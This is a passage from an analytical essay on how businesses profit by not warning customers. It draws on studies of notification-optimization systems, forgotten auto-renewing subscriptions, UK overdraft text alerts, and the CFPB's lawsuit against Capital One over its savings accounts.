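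They advise managers to choose more carefully which customers to call. Among customers with steady spending and little use beyond their plan, 8.1% of those phoned left, compared with 8.8% of those not phoned, which is no clear difference. Among customers with erratic spending and heavy use beyond their plan, 14.3% of those phoned left, compared with 6.8% of those not phoned, and the company took in about $42 less per person phoned over three months. A company that followed the advice would phone the first group but not the second, even though its records showed that people in both groups were on the wrong plan.

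### Systems that decide whether to send

A retention campaign makes this choice once, but systems that send phone notifications make it many times a day for each user. Several companies have published how theirs work.

Meta (2022) describes a system for Instagram's daily digest, a notification that lists new stories from people a user follows. An earlier model sent it to users who were likely to click, but many of them were so active that they would have seen the stories anyway. Engineers randomly dropped each digest with a probability of 50%. They used the results to train a model that estimated how much a digest raised each user's chance of being active, then sent only the highest-scoring digests within a fixed volume. Instagram sent far fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. A system that learns when not to send a message can therefore benefit users, in this case by sparing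 them notifications that did little for them.

The digest model judges each message by itself. LinkedIn has used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from past records which sequence of decisions brings the highest total reward. In the version that Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022) describe in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the program chooses between sending a notification and not sending it, and the reward for each choice is

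$$r=\omega_s\times\text{visits}+\omega_c\times\text{click}-\omega_v\times\text{sent}$$

Here "visits" counts the user's visits before the next decision, "click" is the predicted chance that she opens the notification, and "sent" is 1 if the system sends it and 0 if not. Engineers set the three weights. The last term penalizes each notification sent, to keep the system from sending too many. The program maximizes the sum of present and future rewards, with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. It sent 1.73% fewer notifications than the previous system and raised visits by 0.24%, and LinkedIn extended it to all users.

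*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer LinkedIn system that chooses among a push notification, a badge on the app's icon and no message. The system adds up discounted rewards only up to a fixed horizon. For each notification, it receives a list of permitted actions, which may contain only one. It raised visits by a further 0.72% compared with a reinforcement-learning system of the earlier type.

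Other constraints apply across all users. The marketing system of Wei and colleagues has a budget, a cap on messages per person and limits on unwanted side effects. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a penalty that lowers the score of any notification too similar to recent ones, because people who find notifications repetitive may switch them off.

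These designs guard against sending too many messages. In LinkedIn's formula, sending a message carries a penalty of *ω<sub>v</sub>*, and holding one back carries no penalty unless the user visits less as a result. The formula does not include the user's own loss from not knowing something. That is reasonable for news of a colleague's work anniversary, and none of these companies describes using such a system to decide whether to tell someone about a charge. But if a company used the same kind of system for renewal reminders and counted payments as the reward, a reminder to a dormant user would score badly on every term, because she is unlikely to click on it, it adds to the volume, and it may lead her to stop paying.

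### Three routes to silence

A system can learn not to warn users only if it has sent the warning to enough people to measure the effect. The reward must also include the payments that a warning would end. The $160,000 example meets these conditions. The silence can then sustain itself, because a system that stops writing to dormant users gets no new data on how they would respond. Wei and colleagues build in some random variation partly for this reason, but it covers only the actions that the system's constraints allow.

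In other cases the system never had the option of warning the user. Duolingo, the language-learning app, has published data on 200 million practice reminders, including which template it used for each. A program that picks the best template for a practice reminder will never tell anyone that a subscription is about to renew, whatever its reward. Companies also divide the work between programs. *Reinforcement Learning-based Product Delivery Frequency Control* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a Facebook system in which one program decides how many promotional notifications a user gets and others decide what they contain. If nobody has written a renewal notice, all of these programs can work perfectly and the user still won't hear about the charge.

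The third route is a person's decision to exclude a group. A marketing manager might set a rule that no campaign goes to accounts inactive for 90 days, to save money or avoid spam complaints. Even LinkedIn's new marketing system kept marketers' criteria for who could receive each campaign. *Auto-renew off as a signal for retention journeys*, advice from the retention software vendor Subsets, suggests that an active subscriber may get a reminder of the service's value while a disengaged one "may be held out or routed differently". This advice concerns people who have already switched off automatic renewal, so leaving them alone does them little harm. Applied to people whose renewal is still on, the same rule would keep the warning from those most likely to need it. The US consumer finance regulator accused Capital One of similarly leaving savers out of marketing for a better-paying account.

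These routes can combine. For example, a manager may turn a trial's results into a fixed exclusion that stays in place long after anyone remembers the trial. Each route needs a different fix. Changing the reward can correct a system that has learned not to warn, but it won't create a warning that no one has written or help customers whom a rule removes before they reach the optimizer.

### Whether a longer view helps

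One defence of optimization is that silence looks profitable only in the short run. A customer who discovers a year of forgotten charges may demand a refund, warn her friends and never come back. If the system took these costs into account, it might learn to send the reminder.

Many systems optimize over only a short period. Duolingo's data record whether a user responded within two hours of a practice reminder. Liu and colleagues tuned Facebook's discount factor for daily decisions between 0.25 and 0.9. Even at 0.9, an effect 30 days later counts for about 4% of its size, and an effect a year later for practically nothing.

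Trials are also short. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical experiments last between three days and three months. When customers decide whether to renew at fixed intervals, such as every 30 days, a trial of ordinary length may not measure retention accurately.

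Longer trials have sometimes reversed an early result. When Facebook filtered out less relevant notifications, the time people spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. Facebook also tested some users' feeds without the usual penalties for clickbait and similar material. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. In both cases users could notice the quality of what they were getting and adjust their habits.

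Most of the workshop's participants thought that such reversals are rare and that published work overstates them because they make interesting reading. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. This offers limited reassurance to either side, because two months is too short to catch most of the damage from a year of unnoticed charges.

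Counting payments further into the future can give a service more reason not to remind dormant subscribers. The $80 in the example is a little over five months of payments at $15. If the service counts a full year instead, each customer who stays is worth $180, before discounting or later cancellations, and the reminder costs it $18 per dormant user instead of $8. A longer horizon favours the warning only if it also includes delayed costs of silence that grow faster than the extra payments.

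With the original figures, the service gains $8 per dormant user by staying silent. If 5% of these users eventually discover the charges, each discovery must cost the service more than $160 in refunds, complaints and lost business before a reminder becomes more profitable than silence. If 40% discover them, the threshold falls to $20. A reminder is therefore most likely to be profitable when customers are likely to notice the charges, can easily get their money back, or might otherwise have returned. It is least likely to be profitable for people who never check their statements, who also lose the most.

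Optimizing over a longer horizon may also favour the wrong kind of message. Liu and colleagues motivate their system with an inactive user who seems not worth messaging today but would become a regular user after several waves of messages. By contrast, *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (2026) reports that a push has minimal estimated value for a rarely active user who still hasn't opened the app by night. Even if Liu and colleagues are right, the messages their example supports are invitations to come back, and a dormant subscriber could receive a dozen of them without learning that she is still paying.

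Lost trust is also difficult to measure with a holdout group. If customers complain publicly about forgotten charges, people who got the reminder and people who didn't will read the same complaints. Both groups may trust the company less, so comparing them will not reveal the loss. The company would have to estimate the loss some other way and include it in the reward, and a manager under pressure to raise revenue can set that estimate to almost anything.

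The company could instead count the customer's loss directly, using the harm penalty that Richens and colleagues proposed. If sending the reminder is the baseline, not sending it causes each dormant user an expected harm of $8, exactly what the company gains. Any weight above one on that harm makes the reminder the better choice, whether or not the user finds out about the charges. A company could also send required notices under a fixed rule that the optimizer cannot override.

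## Renewal reminders that are not sent

In the $160,000 example, the video service gained $8 for each dormant user it didn't remind. A real service's gain depends on how long people keep paying for something they no longer want.

Most subscriptions renew automatically. Regulators call such a contract a negative option, because the customer's silence counts as consent to another charge. A free trial works the same way once the customer has entered her card details.

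Some contracts also limit when a customer may cancel. Suppose a $120 annual contract renews unless the customer cancels in its final month, and she has a 10% chance of thinking about it in any given month. She has a 72% chance of thinking about it at least once during the year, but only a 10% chance of doing so in the final month, when she can cancel. If she could cancel at any time, her expected loss at the next renewal would be about $34. With the one-month window it is $108, unless she thinks of it early and leaves herself a note.

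### What one forgotten subscription costs

Suppose a customer no longer wants a monthly service, and at each renewal she reconsiders it with probability λ. If she reconsiders, she cancels before paying. If she doesn't, she pays once more and faces the same odds a month later. The expected number of unwanted payments, *E*, therefore satisfies *E* = (1 − λ)(1 + *E*), which gives

$$E=\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

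At $10 a month and λ = 0.1, she makes an average of nine unwanted payments and loses $90. If a reminder before every renewal raised λ to 0.5, her average loss would fall to $10. A single reminder before the first renewal would cut it only to $50, because half the time she would miss the reminder, pay $10 and then lose another $90 on average.

Customers vary widely around these averages. At λ = 0.1, just over half of such customers have cancelled by the seventh renewal, but 28% are still paying after a year and 8% after two years. Reminders also help the least attentive customers most. Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.1 saves ten payments, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 saves less than a fifth of a payment.

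The difficulty is estimating λ. A company's records show who stays, but not who would have left if they had thought about it.

### When the card expires

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) gets around this problem by looking at what happens when a bank replaces a customer's expired or lost card. A subscription service usually needs the new card details before it can charge her again. When it does, a subscription that would have renewed automatically ends unless she provides them, so she has to decide whether she still wants it.

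They used records from a large American card network for August 2017 to December 2021 and picked ten large subscription services in fields such as entertainment, home security and newspapers. Their agreement with the network forbids naming the services, so they call them A to J. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions whose card came up for replacement 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up.

The services lost an average of 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, but 8% in each of the two months around a card replacement. Service I lost more than 30% of its subscribers over the replacement. Purchases of groceries and petrol on the new card returned almost exactly to their earlier level. This suggests that cardholders hadn't simply moved their subscriptions to another card, because their other spending on the new card should then have dropped too.

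To work out what this means for revenue, Einav and colleagues built two models. In the first, customers fail to cancel because of inattention. The value of the service to a subscriber, minus its price, drifts from month to month:

$$v_t=\rho\,v_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

Here *ρ* measures how stable her taste for the service is, and *ε* is a random change. She cancels if *v* is below zero when she reconsiders her subscription. She always reconsiders in the month her card is replaced, and in any other month she does so with probability λ. A third parameter sets how much new subscribers value the service when they join. With only these three parameters per service, the model closely reproduces the observed cancellations.

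The estimates of λ average 0.18 and range from 0.045 to 0.50. In the simple model above, a subscriber would make an average of 21 unwanted payments at the lowest estimate and one at the highest.

Einav and colleagues then simulated ten years of payments and compared them with what fully attentive subscribers would pay. The table shows five of the ten services. The two columns that give months leave out subscribers who would never cancel even if they reconsidered every month.

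| Service | λ | Months subscribed | Months if fully attentive | Extra revenue from inattention | Extra revenue if customers must actively renew every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.50 | 23.8 | 20.4 | 14% | 11% |
| C | 0.27 | 21.8 | 13.7 | 51% | 34% |
| A | 0.11 | 37.0 | 13.7 | 110% | 55% |
| I | 0.045 | 54.7 | 3.9 | 116% | 55% |
| B | 0.18 | 14.2 | 3.9 | 230% | 134% |
| Average of all ten | 0.18 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 87% | 49% |

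Service I has the least attentive subscribers, but service B gains the most from inattention. New subscribers to B value it barely more than it costs, so nearly all of them would soon leave if they were paying attention. About a quarter of service I's subscribers would stay for the full ten years even if they were. The profit from not sending reminders therefore depends on how many customers want to leave as well as on how many forget.

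In the second model, subscribers are attentive every month but find cancelling a nuisance. When the card changes, renewing becomes the nuisance instead. Extra revenue in this model averages 120% and ranges from 17% to 259%. The card data cannot show which model is right, because both fit equally well for half of the services and the inattention model fits slightly better for the other half. Some of the estimated nuisance costs are also implausibly large. Einav and colleagues summarize the two results by saying these frictions "roughly double seller revenues on average".

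The true figure could be higher, because some services receive new card details automatically, so their subscribers never have to decide. Einav and colleagues calculate that if only 75% of subscribers reconsidered when their card was replaced, the average in the inattention model would rise from 87% to 108%. The true figure could also be lower, because the simulations assume that no one who leaves returns. About a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more came back during the 25-month study, and some of those people may have let the subscription lapse by accident.

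The card records hint that less financially sophisticated customers help pay for other customers' cheaper subscriptions. About 1.4% of the cardholders had used their card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow that the researchers take as a sign of low financial sophistication. Inattention raised revenue from these cardholders by an average of 227%, compared with 87% for everyone else. The researchers found no meaningful differences by the demographics of the area where people did most of their shopping.

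Finally, they simulated a rule under which a subscription ends unless the customer renews it. With yearly renewal, the average extra revenue from inattention would fall from 87% to 67%. Renewal every six months would reduce it to 49%, and every three months to 28%. In the second model, renewal every six months would reduce it from 120% to 63%. Such a rule is much stronger than a reminder, since a customer who ignores a reminder goes on paying. The simulations assume that prices stay the same and that the same people sign up.

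### Why people don't cancel

The economist Avner Strulov-Shlain, in *Discussion*, a set of slides on the paper, accepts that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers. He calls this bad, "but unclear just how bad", because that depends on why they don't cancel. They may have forgotten, found cancelling too much trouble, or grown to like the service.

A woman pays $10 a month for a service that is now worth $4 to her. If she has forgotten it, she loses $6 a month, which a reminder could save her. If she thinks about it every month but can't face an hour on the phone to cancel, her problem is obstruction, and a reminder won't help. If the service were instead worth $12 to her, she would lose nothing. Her monthly payments look the same in all three cases. The simple model's $90 is therefore an upper bound, reached only if the forgotten service is worth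 nothing to her.

Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the main cause, though they call the evidence circumstantial. They cite a Danish government study in which subscribers whose payments failed were 70% more likely to cancel. But a failed payment, like an expired card, also changes what happens if the customer does nothing, so this finding is ambiguous in the same way. They also cite a survey that bears more directly on the question, in which nearly 90% of respondents underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. People who kept paying only to avoid the trouble of cancelling would be more likely to know the amount.

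Strulov-Shlain also objects that data on existing subscribers leave out people who never subscribe. If customers know that they forget things, some will refuse an offer that renews automatically. The data would then overstate what a seller gains from inattention. They would also understate what customers would gain from protection, because more people would sign up if they were less likely to get stuck with a subscription they didn't want. He adds that, in theory, protecting customers might raise a seller's revenue.

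### Readers who expected to forget

In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) tested this idea at a large European newspaper. Between May and August 2018, 1,389,869 readers who reached its paywall saw an offer of a trial subscription. The trial was randomly set to renew or end automatically, to last two or four weeks, and to cost nothing or €0.99. The researchers dropped one of the eight versions from the main analysis because of a technical error. The full price, after a two-month introductory rate, was €34.99 a month.

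When a trial was going to end automatically, the newspaper emailed the reader about five days before with a one-click link to renew, and sent several more emails if she didn't respond. It could evidently send timely reminders when it would lose a subscriber if the reader did nothing.

Automatic renewal deterred many readers from subscribing. During the trial period, 35% fewer took out any subscription with the newspaper when the offer renewed automatically than when it didn't.

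Readers who accepted an automatically renewing trial often went on to pay. In the two-week, €0.99 version, 182 readers took the trial, and 85 of them (47%) were still subscribed in the two weeks after it ended. Of the 475 who took the same trial with automatic cancellation, 75 (16%) were still subscribed. About 211,000 readers had seen each offer, so automatic renewal left the newspaper with ten more subscribers and 293 fewer people who had tried the paper. About half of the 85 didn't visit the newspaper's site at all in those two weeks, compared with 9% of the 75. In an earlier version of their study, Miller and colleagues reported that roughly half of all readers who took an automatically renewing trial continued to a full-price subscription.

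The newspaper's advantage faded. For several months after the trial, readers who had seen the automatic-renewal offer spent 20% to 38% more days subscribed than the others, but after a year they spent fewer. Over the whole period, 23% fewer of them ever subscribed. Even in the 20 months after the trial, when everyone could choose from the same contracts, 7% fewer of them subscribed, which suggests that some held the offer against the newspaper.

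The effect on revenue is less clear. Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes Navdeep Sahni, one of the researchers, as saying that automatic cancellation is eventually "the strategy that pays off". But in the 2026 paper, cumulative revenue per reader stayed about 2.5 cents higher under automatic renewal, compared with average revenue of 29 cents. By month 16 that difference could have been due to chance. The newspaper lost subscribers by exploiting forgetfulness, but it did not clearly lose money over 20 months.

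Miller and colleagues also fitted a model to the results. They estimate that 46% of readers are "inert", meaning that in any month they have an 85% chance of failing to cancel a subscription they no longer want. That corresponds to λ = 0.15, close to the average of 0.18 from the card data. They also estimate that 92% of inert readers know this about themselves, but this figure is much less certain than the fall in sign-ups, which they observed directly. In the main model, an inert reader either predicts her own forgetfulness exactly or thinks she never forgets. According to Stanford's summary of an earlier version, more than 40% were unaware of how they would behave.

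The two studies are compatible because they cover different people. Einav and colleagues studied people who had already subscribed. Many people who expect to forget don't sign up for automatic renewal, so those who do are more forgetful than the public and less aware of it. The card data may therefore accurately measure what inattentive subscribers pay but overstate what a company gains by offering automatic renewal instead of a contract that ends by itself.

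A company that tests its reminders with a holdout group can measure how many payments a reminder ends, but only among existing subscribers. It can't count the people who would have joined if they had trusted it to remind them. Miller and colleagues suggest that a business that can credibly promise easy cancellation and timely reminders might end up with more customers and more revenue. Making that promise credible is hard because customers can't check it until the renewal date.

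The newspaper's readers were also in a good position to protect themselves. They learned the renewal terms before signing up, they could read up to ten articles a week for free, and they could buy a one-day pass for €2. Fewer customers would avoid unwanted renewals if the terms were harder to find or the service had no substitute.

### How long to make a free trial

Nguyen (2025), in *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer*, works out what a company should do if all its customers foresee their own forgetting. In this model, a customer knows from the start what the service is worth to her. If that is less than the renewal price *P*, she wants to cancel before the trial ends, and she chooses how much effort to put into remembering. Remembering takes more effort the further away the date is. Her best choice gives her a probability *q* of cancelling in time:

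$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau P}},\qquad \tau=\frac{\tau_0}{1+\beta T}$$

*T* is the length of the trial, *τ₀* is how easily she pays attention on the day she signs up, and *β* is how quickly that ability fades. A higher price makes her try harder to remember, but a longer trial makes her more likely to forget. With the values from Nguyen's simulation (*τ₀* = 1, *β* = 0.2 and a price of 8) and *T* in days, her chance of forgetting is 3% for a 7-day trial, 24% for 30 days and 35% for 60 days.

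The company collects *P* from everyone who forgets, which Nguyen calls "inattentive revenue", so it has a reason to lengthen the trial. But customers expect this, and a longer trial makes the offer less attractive to them. The company does best to lengthen the trial only until the extra revenue from forgetting no longer makes up for the loss of appeal. This could explain why services offer 30 or 60 days when a few would be enough to judge a music catalogue. The model also predicts that longer trials go with higher renewal prices, and that companies would shorten their trials if a law made cancelling easier.

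The evidence for this trade-off is mixed. Nguyen cites an experiment at a software company in which cutting a trial from 30 days to 7 raised the number of subscribers. That fits the model, but it doesn't show that customers had been afraid of forgetting. At the newspaper, four-week trials attracted slightly more subscribers than two-week trials, though the difference could be chance. One reason may be that the customers in Nguyen's model get no benefit from the trial, so a longer one can only deter them, whereas the newspaper's readers got two more weeks of articles. The chance of forgetting in the formula also never exceeds one half, however long the trial lasts. The card data suggest that forgetting is far more common than that, at least once people have started paying.

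### Testing the reminder itself

None of these studies tested a reminder. The phone calls that Ascarza and colleagues studied recommended a different plan. The obvious experiment would tell randomly chosen subscribers "We will charge you $15 on Friday", include a link to cancel, and count how many leave. Any large subscription service could run it within a month or two, but published results are very hard to find. The two closest substitutes each differ from a renewal notice in an important way.

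Wang, Lu and Shi (2022), in *Does Customer Email Engagement Improve Profitability?*, analysed a randomized trial at an American car wash chain, whose subscribers pay $10 to $40 a month for unlimited washes. All 4,077 new subscribers in the trial received two emails in the first month. In the second month, 2,451 received two more and the other 1,626 received none. The emails gave company news and reminded people that they had a subscription, but did not announce a coming charge.

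The extra emails made customers 7.4% more likely to still be subscribed five months later and increased their use of the service by 7.0%. Customers known as sleeping dogs do the opposite and leave when a company contacts them. But the customers in this trial had joined within the past two months and had averaged about three washes in the month before the extra emails began. A reminder probably affects someone who has just started using a service differently from someone who stopped using it a year ago.

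The trial also revealed another reason for a company not to send reminders. Each extra wash costs the chain money. Emails raised its profit from customers on the most expensive plan and infrequent visitors on the middle plan, but lowered it from frequent visitors on the middle plan and everyone on the basic plan. Wang and colleagues advise the chain to email only the groups whose profit rose, which they estimate would raise profits by 17.8%. The remaining customers would get no reminder to use washes they had already paid for.

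The other substitute comes from a fraud case. Between 2000 and 2007, the telemarketing company Suntasia tricked people into practically worthless subscriptions and charged them an average of $239 each. After the US Federal Trade Commission sued the company, a court had letters sent to its current subscribers. The letters told people who had enrolled before February 1, 2007 that their subscriptions would continue unless they phoned or posted a form to cancel, and told those who had enrolled later that their subscriptions would end unless they asked to keep them.

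*Knowing when to Quit* (Letzler, Sandler and colleagues, 2017) compared the two groups. When cancellation was automatic, 99.8% of subscribers left, compared with only 36.8% when they had to act, according to an account one of the researchers wrote for LSE Business Review. Subscribers' enrolment dates, not chance, determined which letter they got. Those who had already put up with the charges for longer may have been less attentive to begin with, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 63 percentage points.

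If one notice persuaded 37% of forgetful customers to cancel, it would reduce the expected loss in the $10 example from $90 to about $63. A renewal email might prompt more cancellations than Suntasia's letter, which had five complicated paragraphs and required customers to phone or mail a reply. But the letter also told people that the government had sued the company charging them, which should alarm them more than an ordinary renewal notice would.

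The letter also helped subscribers in richer neighbourhoods more than those in poorer ones. Before the lawsuit, subscribers in poorer neighbourhoods were 2.3 percentage points more likely to cancel, but among people who had to act on the letter, they were 6.5 points less likely to cancel. A warning that is hard to read can therefore miss many of the people who would otherwise have protected themselves.

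### Companies that cancel dormant accounts

Netflix began cancelling dormant accounts in 2020. Next TV's *Netflix Reaching Out to Inactive Subscribers, Automatically Cancelling Dormant Accounts* quotes the company's announcement that these accounts were "already factored into our financial guidance", so investors had no reason to expect a shortfall. But the policy covered only the accounts that had gone unused the longest, since Netflix waited more than two years before asking members who had stopped watching whether they wanted to keep their subscriptions.

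In the simple model, if people forget their subscriptions at a steady rate and λ is 0.1, 8% of dormant accounts at any time have been dormant for at least two years. If λ is 0.05, the share is 29%. Either way, most dormant subscribers would not have been dormant long enough to get the email.

Netflix made its announcement as the first messages were going out, so it could not say how many members would confirm, how many would let their accounts lapse, or how many of the lapsed members would come back. The last number would be especially useful because it would show how often automatic cancellation removes someone who wanted to stay.

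The policy would cost other companies much more. Einav and colleagues estimate that service B would lose about 70% of its revenue if all its subscribers were fully attentive. They suggest that regulators could require active renewal only for accounts that have been dormant for some time, which would spare regular users the trouble. Strulov-Shlain proposes a partial refund for any period in which a customer doesn't use the service. With a 50% refund on a $15 subscription, a dormant subscriber would lose $7.50 a month instead of $15, and the refund on her card statement might remind her to cancel.

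## Fees not flagged and better rates not mentioned

Researchers have run the kind of experiment on bank fees that is missing for renewal notices. British banks texted randomly chosen customers only hours before a charge, and the researchers measured how much less those customers paid.

### A text before the deadline

An overdraft lets a customer spend more than she has in her current account. The slides *Two Studies of Overdraft Alerts* (2018) list what British banks typically charged for one at the time.

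| Charge | What happens | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Arranged overdraft | The customer borrows within a limit she agreed with the bank | £3 a day or £6 a month, plus interest |
| Unarranged overdraft | A payment takes her past the limit, or below zero if she has none, and the bank lets it through | Some mix of £5 to £10 a day, interest and a fee for each payment |
| Unpaid item | The bank refuses the payment | £6 to £15 |

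Some people use an overdraft deliberately, as a convenient loan, while others don't know they are borrowing. The UK's competition regulator matched a survey to bank records and found that half of recent overdraft users didn't know they had used one. In an American study, 60% of overdraft users said they had thought they had enough money in the account.

British banks took in £2.3 billion from overdrafts in 2016, according to *Time to act* (Adams, Grubb and colleagues, 2018), a report for the banks' regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Banks earned about ten times as much per pound lent through unarranged overdrafts as through arranged ones.

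Regulators had already persuaded banks to send customers an annual summary of their charges, but the summaries made no difference to what people paid. Banks also offered text alerts on request. These did help, but by early 2015 only 3% to 8% of customers had signed up for any kind of alert. People who lose track of their balance are probably slow to sign up for a service that tracks it. The competition regulator therefore gave the larger banks until February 2018 to enrol their customers automatically in alerts about unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items.

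The alerts are just-in-time, meaning they arrive while the customer can still avoid the charge. A typical one told her that she would have an unpaid item that day unless she transferred money before a cut-off time. The bank often sent it early in the morning, leaving her a few hours to act.

The February deadline let the researchers test these alerts without denying them to anyone for long. One bank enrolled about 69,000 randomly chosen customers in November 2017, while about 358,000 others waited until the deadline. In three further trials, all the customers got the compulsory alerts and some got extra ones. The trials covered more than a million customers at two major banks, leaving out dormant accounts and people with comfortable balances.

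*Sending out an SMS* (Grubb, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Automatic enrolment in text alerts cut charges for unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items by 17% to 19%. A similar alert about arranged overdrafts cut those charges by 4% to 8%. The paper estimates that customers across the whole market would save £170 million to £240 million a year. That is roughly 7% to 10% of what banks earned from overdrafts in 2016, and a fair measure of how much they had been earning by not sending the alerts.

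In the FCA's earlier analysis of the same trials, charges for unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items were 13% to 18% lower, but the average customer saved only about 40p to 45p a month. That average includes the many people who never pay these charges.

Some banks gave up fee income by enrolling customers before the regulator ordered it. Caflisch, Grubb and colleagues (2018), in an earlier study also called *Sending out an SMS*, used records from two banks that enrolled customers in stages. They compared customers already enrolled with those still waiting and found that charges fell by 21% to 25%. These estimates are a little higher than the trial's, perhaps because the banks did not assign customers at random.

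### Why early warnings did less

Grubb and colleagues tested whether customers would do better with more time by sending alerts when a balance fell below £50 or £100, before the customer had borrowed anything. These early warnings added no statistically significant benefit, although the researchers could not rule out a worthwhile one.

The customers' behaviour suggests why. The just-in-time alerts barely changed people's average balances or how often they logged in, but people dealt with overdrafts more quickly. More than 15% of unarranged overdrafts ended within an hour of the alert or of the cut-off time, and fewer lasted two days or more. In a telephone survey, between 51% and 61% of customers said they had moved money from savings after an alert. A low-balance alert gives no deadline and no charge to avoid, so people may find it easy to put off responding.

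Customers showed little sign of growing tired of the alerts. Between 84% and 90% of those surveyed found them helpful. Under 2% opted out at one bank, and under 10% at the other, where customers could opt out by replying to a text. The trials lasted only months, so they might have missed a slower loss of attention.

### Who avoided the charges

Customers who rarely paid charges, over 90% of the total, gained most in percentage terms. Caflisch and colleagues found that these customers avoided up to half of the charges they would otherwise have paid, while heavy users still paid most of theirs.

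The total fell by much less than half because a few people pay most of the charges. In 2016, 3% of customers paid 76% of all unarranged overdraft charges. Percentages also don't show how much money each group saves. For example, an infrequent user who would pay £12 a year and avoids half saves £6, while a heavy user who would pay £400 and avoids a tenth saves £40. In the researchers' slides, heavy users often saved the most in pounds, but there were too few of them to be sure.

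Grubb and colleagues calculate that, before the trials, customers could have avoided over half of their overdrafts by using cheaper money already available to them, in a savings account or on a credit card. The alerts helped them save less than half of what they could have saved this way.

The trials show that an estimate of harm by omission would be far too high if it counted every charge that a customer had the money to avoid. With a text message as the baseline, the harm is the 17% to 19% of charges that the texts prevented. The remaining charges may come from people who saw the message too late, preferred to leave their savings alone, or had no savings to use. A better message might prevent some of these, but no one can tell how many without testing one.

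### Messages with side effects

A warning about one fee can also lead a customer to incur another. Paolina Medina's *Side Effects of Nudging* (2021) describes a randomized experiment in which some users of a personal-finance app in Brazil got reminders that a credit card payment was due. Those users paid less in credit card late fees but more in bank overdraft fees, which cancelled part of the saving. Paying the card on time evidently left some people with too little in their accounts to cover later payments.

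The researchers found no such increase in other charges from the British alerts, which prompted customers to move money into the account. A company that tests a reminder should therefore count all the fees a customer pays, not only the one it warned her about.

*Unshrouding* (Alan, Cemalcilar and colleagues, 2018) studied marketing messages at a Turkish bank whose overdrafts cost about 60% a year. Customers who got a message offering a large discount on overdrafts used them less, despite the lower price. Messages that mentioned overdrafts without giving a price increased their use. Neither change lasted long after the messages stopped.

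Their explanation is that customers underestimate the cost of an overdraft and seldom think about it, so even a discount reminds them that they are paying. One would expect people to treat a shrouded attribute this way, like the extras in the hotel example. If the Turkish bank had let software choose whichever message earned the most, the software would probably have learned to send the one that left out the price.

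### Two savings accounts

A customer can at least see an overdraft fee on her statement, but a saver sees only the interest she receives and isn't told that her bank pays other customers more.

Capital One, a large American bank, had two nearly identical savings accounts from 2019. In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued it over how it treated holders of the older one. The details below come mainly from the CFPB's *Complaint & Demand for Jury Trial* (2025). Capital One denies wrongdoing, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

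The older account, 360 Savings, came from an online bank known for its high rates, which Capital One bought in 2012. Capital One advertised it as a "high interest" account with "one of the nation's best savings rates". When it raised the rate in 2017 and 2018, it told customers they had nothing to do but enjoy the extra interest.

In September 2019 the bank introduced 360 Performance Savings and stopped opening 360 Savings accounts. Both were online accounts with no monthly fee and no minimum balance, and the CFPB found no material difference in their terms except the interest rate.

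| Date | 360 Savings | 360 Performance Savings | Difference per year on $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 1.00% | 1.90% | $90 |
| Late 2020 | 0.30% | 0.40% | $10 |
| January 2023 | 0.30% | 3.30% | $300 |
| January 2024 | 0.30% | 4.35% | $405 |
| April 2026 | 1.00% | 3.20% | $220 |

The last row comes from Quartz. The older account's rate stayed at 0.30% from December 2020 until at least August 2024, while the central bank's main interest rate rose from near zero to over 5%.

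In late 2020, a message telling a saver about the new account would have been worth $10 a year to her, and she might reasonably have ignored it. Three years later, the same message was worth forty times as much. Because the bank raised the new account's rate and left the old one's unchanged, its early decision not to write to these customers cost them more and more.

### What the bank allegedly left out

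The CFPB alleges that Capital One promoted the new account by email, post and targeted advertising on its banking site to customers who held its credit cards, checking accounts and fixed-term deposits. It allegedly did not send these promotions to people with 360 Savings accounts, who had the most obvious use for them. If so, the company excluded this group by rule, not through an algorithm that had learned which customers to skip.

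The bank allegedly gave branch employees even more explicit instructions, telling them they "must not proactively mention the ability to convert" an account. They could offer a conversion in only four situations, all involving a customer who already knew about the new account or had complained about her rate. A saver could therefore get the better rate by asking for it, but she had to know it existed.

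Other allegations concern things the bank did. It gave the new account almost the same name, and replaced "360 Savings" with "360 Performance Savings" on the web page where customers compared accounts, without explaining that the old account still existed and paid a lower rate. A customer who saw that page could easily conclude that the bank had renamed her account and was paying her the advertised rate. That is closer to a half-truth than to a pure omission, although the CFPB's charge of deception is based on how the bank had advertised 360 Savings itself.

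The most useful evidence of what a warning would have looked like is a letter from the bank itself. In 2017, when it raised the rate on a different product, 360 Money Market, it wrote to tell 360 Savings customers they "could be earning more". The letter included a chart comparing the two rates and showing the extra interest customers could earn on balances of various sizes.

The bank knew who held these accounts, could reach them at an ordinary cost, and had already designed the message. Comparing its conduct in 2019 with its own in 2017 is stronger than comparing it with other banks, whose records and customers differ. The letter does not show why the bank wrote to savers in 2017 but not in 2019. The bank may have had a commercial reason to move savers into one product and not the other, which would fit the CFPB's account, but the complaint contains no explanation of the 2017 decision.

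Capital One also knew that savers pay little attention. In October 2022 it published a survey in which 57% of respondents checked their savings account less than once a month or never, and 48% did not know their interest rate. By then it was raising the rate on the new account and leaving the old one at 0.30%.

### The bank's reply

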